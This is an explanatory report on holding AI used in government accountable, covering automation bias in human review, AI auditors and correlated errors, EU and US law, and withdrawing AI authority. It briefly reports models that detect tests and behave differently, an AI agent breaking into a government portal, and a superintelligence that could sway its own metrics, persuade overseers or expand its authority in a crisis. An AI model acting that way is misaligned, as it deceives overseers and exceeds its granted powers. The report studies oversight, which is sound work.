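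Accountability first fails when people lack information about how a system reaches its decisions, but secrecy and difficulty are separate causes. Some US courts use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It does little better than untrained volunteers, and any competent statistician could check its method if the maker didn't keep it secret from the courts. Disclosure would not be enough for a system whose reasoning is beyond human understanding, and it may not be enough for some current models either. Rost notes in the second paper that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, a problem that access to their internal numbers and training logs does not solve.

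That paper compares six real arrangements for governing AI and rates US regulation of medical devices highest for accountability. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. It reviews them in advance, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. But none of the devices used generative AI, so the FDA's record does not show how well its methods would work on the systems that are hardest to assess. The ratings are also one person's judgment. Rost acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable AI are also the weakest institutions, so the comparison cannot show whether capability or poor design causes the weak accountability.

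A system could still take part in a debate by giving people a simplified explanation, but that explanation might leave out the part they would have objected to. A superintelligence might also be so persuasive that winning the argument would be weak evidence that it was right.

Judgment is different because an AI has no career or reputation to lose. People can retrain or replace it, but penalties have to fall on the ministers who chose it and the companies that built it. The threat of penalties gives them a reason to demand good evidence before they deploy it, but does much less good if nobody could have found the fault.

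Rost's argument is strongest for one-off choices and weakest for repeated decisions with visible results. People can see that a chess program wins without understanding how it chooses its moves. Sierra Leone's government could likewise judge its medicine software by the results of a randomised trial. Rost replies that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use to judge it and change the economy so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. Having people count the results independently makes the measures harder to influence, and randomised comparisons help show what would have happened without the system. Neither helps if the harm takes 20 years to appear or if nobody thought to measure it.

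Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. At the depot, the planner's best plan was worth 21, with shadow prices of 0.75 for a truck-hour and 0.5 for a cold-storage place. A clerk who has no idea how the software works can prove that no better plan exists:

1. A medicine load is worth 5 and uses resources worth 5. A food load is worth 4 and uses resources worth 4.
2. So no plan can be worth more than the resources available.
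3. Those are worth 24 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 = 21.

The same check works for any linear program, although a large one needs a computer for the arithmetic. A planner could therefore be far cleverer than its overseers and still prove to them that it had solved the problem they set. But the proof takes the data and the values as given, so it would not reveal the flooded road.

### What human reviewers catch

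Governments often promise that a person will review an automated system's decisions. Experiments suggest that this review protects people much less than it appears to.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got only 20% right, and very experienced ones got 45% right.

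Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85%. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored about 73%, even though all of them had taken a course on AI and were free to ignore the advice.

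However, people do not always trust a machine more than they trust another person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This eases the concern that people trust advice more because it comes from a computer, but reviewers who defer to an algorithm as much as to a human expert still miss its errors.

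Reviewers also reject good advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied US judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. The other 10% did better, so some people have knowledge that the software lacks.

These two kinds of mistake matter more as AI improves. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 yes-or-no decisions. They catch 45% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 1% of the right ones:

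| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 450 | 45 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 90 | 99 |
| Wrong after review | 640 | 154 |

The same reviewers improve the weaker system and make the better one worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Routine human review of every decision a superintelligence makes would therefore probably add errors.

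Review can still be worthwhile if officials limit what reviewers may change. If reviewers may only turn refusals into approvals, their mistakes cost the government money but do not deprive anyone of a benefit. Reviewers help most when they have information that the system lacks, such as what an applicant tells them in person.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they generally expect people to do oversight tasks that research suggests they cannot do reliably. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems seem safe and shift blame from the officials who bought them to the staff who review their decisions. He would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

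Agencies could collect some of that evidence cheaply. Caputo suggests monitoring how often each reviewer overrules the AI and how long each case takes. Someone who approves a 30-page file every 20 seconds is not reading it. But a low rate of overruling may just mean that the AI is usually right, so a better test is to plant wrong decisions in the queue and count how many the reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

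### Logs and AI auditors

A complete log, like the one the UAE's control tower is meant to keep, is useful only if someone can interpret it. Suppose a planner recorded one page of reasons each day for each of ten million products. At two minutes a page, reading each day's pages would take more than 40,000 people working eight-hour days. Checking a random sample is manageable but would usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects 100 of the products, a sample of 1,000 pages has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Even a page that makes sense may not give the real reason for the planner's decision.

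Someone also has to keep the log where the supplier cannot control it. According to McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia statistics portal in June 2026, but the agency learned of it only in September, from OpenAI. McMullen recommends a record that an auditor can verify without relying on the agent or its supplier. McMullen's company sells security systems for AI agents and would benefit from such a rule, but the recommendation is sound. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, write that suppliers can also shape what an agency sees, because they configure and update its monitoring tools.

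People could use another AI to read ten million pages, since it wouldn't miss things out of boredom as a human auditor might. Checking an answer usually takes less ability than finding it, so a weaker system that people trust might be able to supervise a stronger one. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments, for example, rejected nearly every cheat.

In that case, the reviewer succeeded in finding a fault it knew to look for. AI systems may also share faults that none of them recognises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

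Shared faults quickly reduce the value of an auditor. Suppose a planner makes 100 errors, and each auditor normally misses 10% of the errors it checks:

| | Errors missed by one auditor | Errors missed by two auditors |
|---|---|---|
| No shared faults | 10 | 1 |
| All the systems share half of the planner's faults | 55 | about 50 |

A second auditor is very useful in the first row and nearly useless in the second. An agency can estimate which row applies by planting errors that people have found independently, though these may not resemble the errors only a superintelligence would make. It should also use some auditors that are not language models. For example, a simple program can compare planned deliveries with the available trucks, and a person can phone a hospital to ask whether its saline arrived.

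The auditors also need human oversight. Caputo would combine audit teams inside agencies with external bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and have a central office review the systems that could do the most harm. Cohen and colleagues propose an Office of Government Integrity to detect and disclose misuse of government technology and data. They argue that American accountability relies too heavily on courts. That criticism is persuasive for automated decisions, because a judge who sees one person's appeal may never learn that the same fault affected thousands of others. But any of these bodies would need staff who understand AI, and AI companies would compete to hire the same people.

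### What the law requires now

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. When a decision falls under the contract or consent exception, people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions has to include suitable safeguards.

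Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. European regulators say the person must have real influence over the result. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bigger gap for allocation is that Article 22 protects only individuals, so a hospital that received too little saline could not invoke it, even though its patients would suffer.

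The EU AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it.

That duty does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed it, with effect from 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as benefits now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The rules for high-risk AI built into products start on 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one aim of the delay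 was to give companies the technical standards they need before the rules apply. Article 14 also depends on people being able to understand a high-risk system well enough to oversee it, which would be doubtful with a superintelligence.

The United States has a general rule instead. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts overturn federal decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem. Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT where the government should set its ozone limit and getting a confident recommendation to lower it from 70 parts per billion to 60. An agency could not lawfully rely on that answer alone. It would have to examine the evidence and compare alternatives itself.

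Coglianese gives the example of staff from the Department of Government Efficiency who asked a language model which contracts at veterans' hospitals were not "directly supporting patient care". The model apparently flagged contracts for critical safety equipment for possible cancellation. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend that anyone run it and follow its output.

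The same law could eventually push agencies to use AI. Coglianese thinks it would almost certainly be arbitrary for an agency to refuse to use a tool that had proved better than people. Jones and Ünel expect courts to look mainly at an agency's published reasons, and to ask how it used AI only if something seems suspicious. That is reasonable while good reasons are hard to fake, but it would offer less protection against a system that could write an excellent justification for any decision.

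### Explaining, contesting, reversing and withdrawing

These laws give people several powers, and having one does not guarantee the others. Suppose an AI agent stops a woman's housing benefit because it infers that she has moved in with her partner.

- **Explain.** She can find out why it stopped the payments.
- **Contest.** She can show that her partner lives elsewhere, and someone with authority has to consider her evidence.
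- **Reverse.** The agency can restart the payments and pay what she missed.
- **Withdraw.** The government can take the decision away from the agent and give it to someone else.

If an AI agent stops someone's payments, a clear explanation does little to help her if nobody will listen to her reply. She may also lose her home before she wins her appeal, and back payments would not return it. Decisions that nobody can reverse have to be checked before they take effect, or the agent should keep paying until she has had a chance to respond.

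Australia eventually reversed the Robodebt debts in bulk, although many people had struggled to contest them individually. A superintelligent system might be excellent at explaining its decisions patiently, reconsidering them within seconds and correcting every similar case. That would be a great improvement for the people affected, but the system would control the whole process unless someone could still withdraw its authority.

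### Could people take the authority back?

Rost describes a precedent for temporary power in the Roman republic, which could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. But a Roman dictator was only one man, and others could judge his conduct and punish him later. Rost also notes that modern emergency powers have often outlasted their emergencies.

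An AI's authority could also grow far beyond what people originally gave it, making it harder to take back. Rost describes three ways this could happen. A legislature may give a successful system more to do through a series of laws, each sensible on its own. The system may exceed its powers in a crisis, and people may approve afterwards because it helped. Or the limits of its authority may be vague, so that an AI in charge of medicines reasonably asks for control of the trucks, and then of the roads.

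A shortage of staff is the most practical obstacle to withdrawing an automated system. Suppose an office with 50 officials decides 50,000 cases a year, then automates the work and keeps only five officials. If the government later withdraws the system, those five can decide 5,000 cases a year, or each can spend the year training four recruits. If they all train recruits, the office has 25 officials after a year and 50,000 people waiting for a decision. If it had kept nobody, no one could train the recruits. After less than three years of automation, Arkansas officials said they could not go back, even though the state still had nurses.

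Skills can fade even among people who keep their jobs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland for *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found them in 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed, but a fall of that size within months is a reason to test for the same effect in other professions.

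The next generation may never learn the skills. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that people who have to compete with AI may invest less in learning and will have fewer successful people to learn from. Carvalho presents this as part of an extreme scenario, not a forecast. Such a loss of skills is more plausible in planning and administration than in chess, which people still study for fun.

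A superintelligence could slow this decline, because it would probably teach very well and might train a new benefits officer in weeks. But people are most likely to withdraw its authority when they have stopped trusting it, and they would then have reason to doubt what it had taught their staff. So they would need at least some textbooks, records and teachers that did not depend on it.

Governments can find out whether withdrawal is still possible by trying it:

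- **Switch the system off in one region for a week, without warning.** Officials measure how long people take to start making decisions and how many they get wrong.
- **Cancel an agent's permissions.** Every connected system should refuse its next instruction. McMullen argues that officials should be able to do this from a single place.
- **Rehearse the decision to withdraw.** A team has to judge whether the system is failing without using its data or advice. If the team cannot do that, the government would not know when to switch it off.
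- **Count the people who could train others.** If the number falls every year, the government can see the problem before the last one retires.

Officials should first test whether offices can work without the system on decisions that can wait, such as permits, because a failed test in emergency medicine could kill someone. A failure would be clear evidence that officials could not withdraw the system in practice, though a pass in a quiet week would not prove that the office could cope in a crisis.

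The harm done by withdrawing an AI matters as much as whether officials are able to withdraw it. Suppose an AI that allocates medicines saves 1,000 more lives a year than officials working alone. Removing it for a year would mean 1,000 extra deaths, so a minister who suspected a hidden fault would probably wait for proof that might never come. But if a simpler program that people could check would save 900 of those lives, removing the AI would mean 100 extra deaths, and a minister could act on a well-founded suspicion. Keeping such a program ready, with people who know how to run it, would do more to preserve the power to withdraw the AI than a law that merely grants that power.
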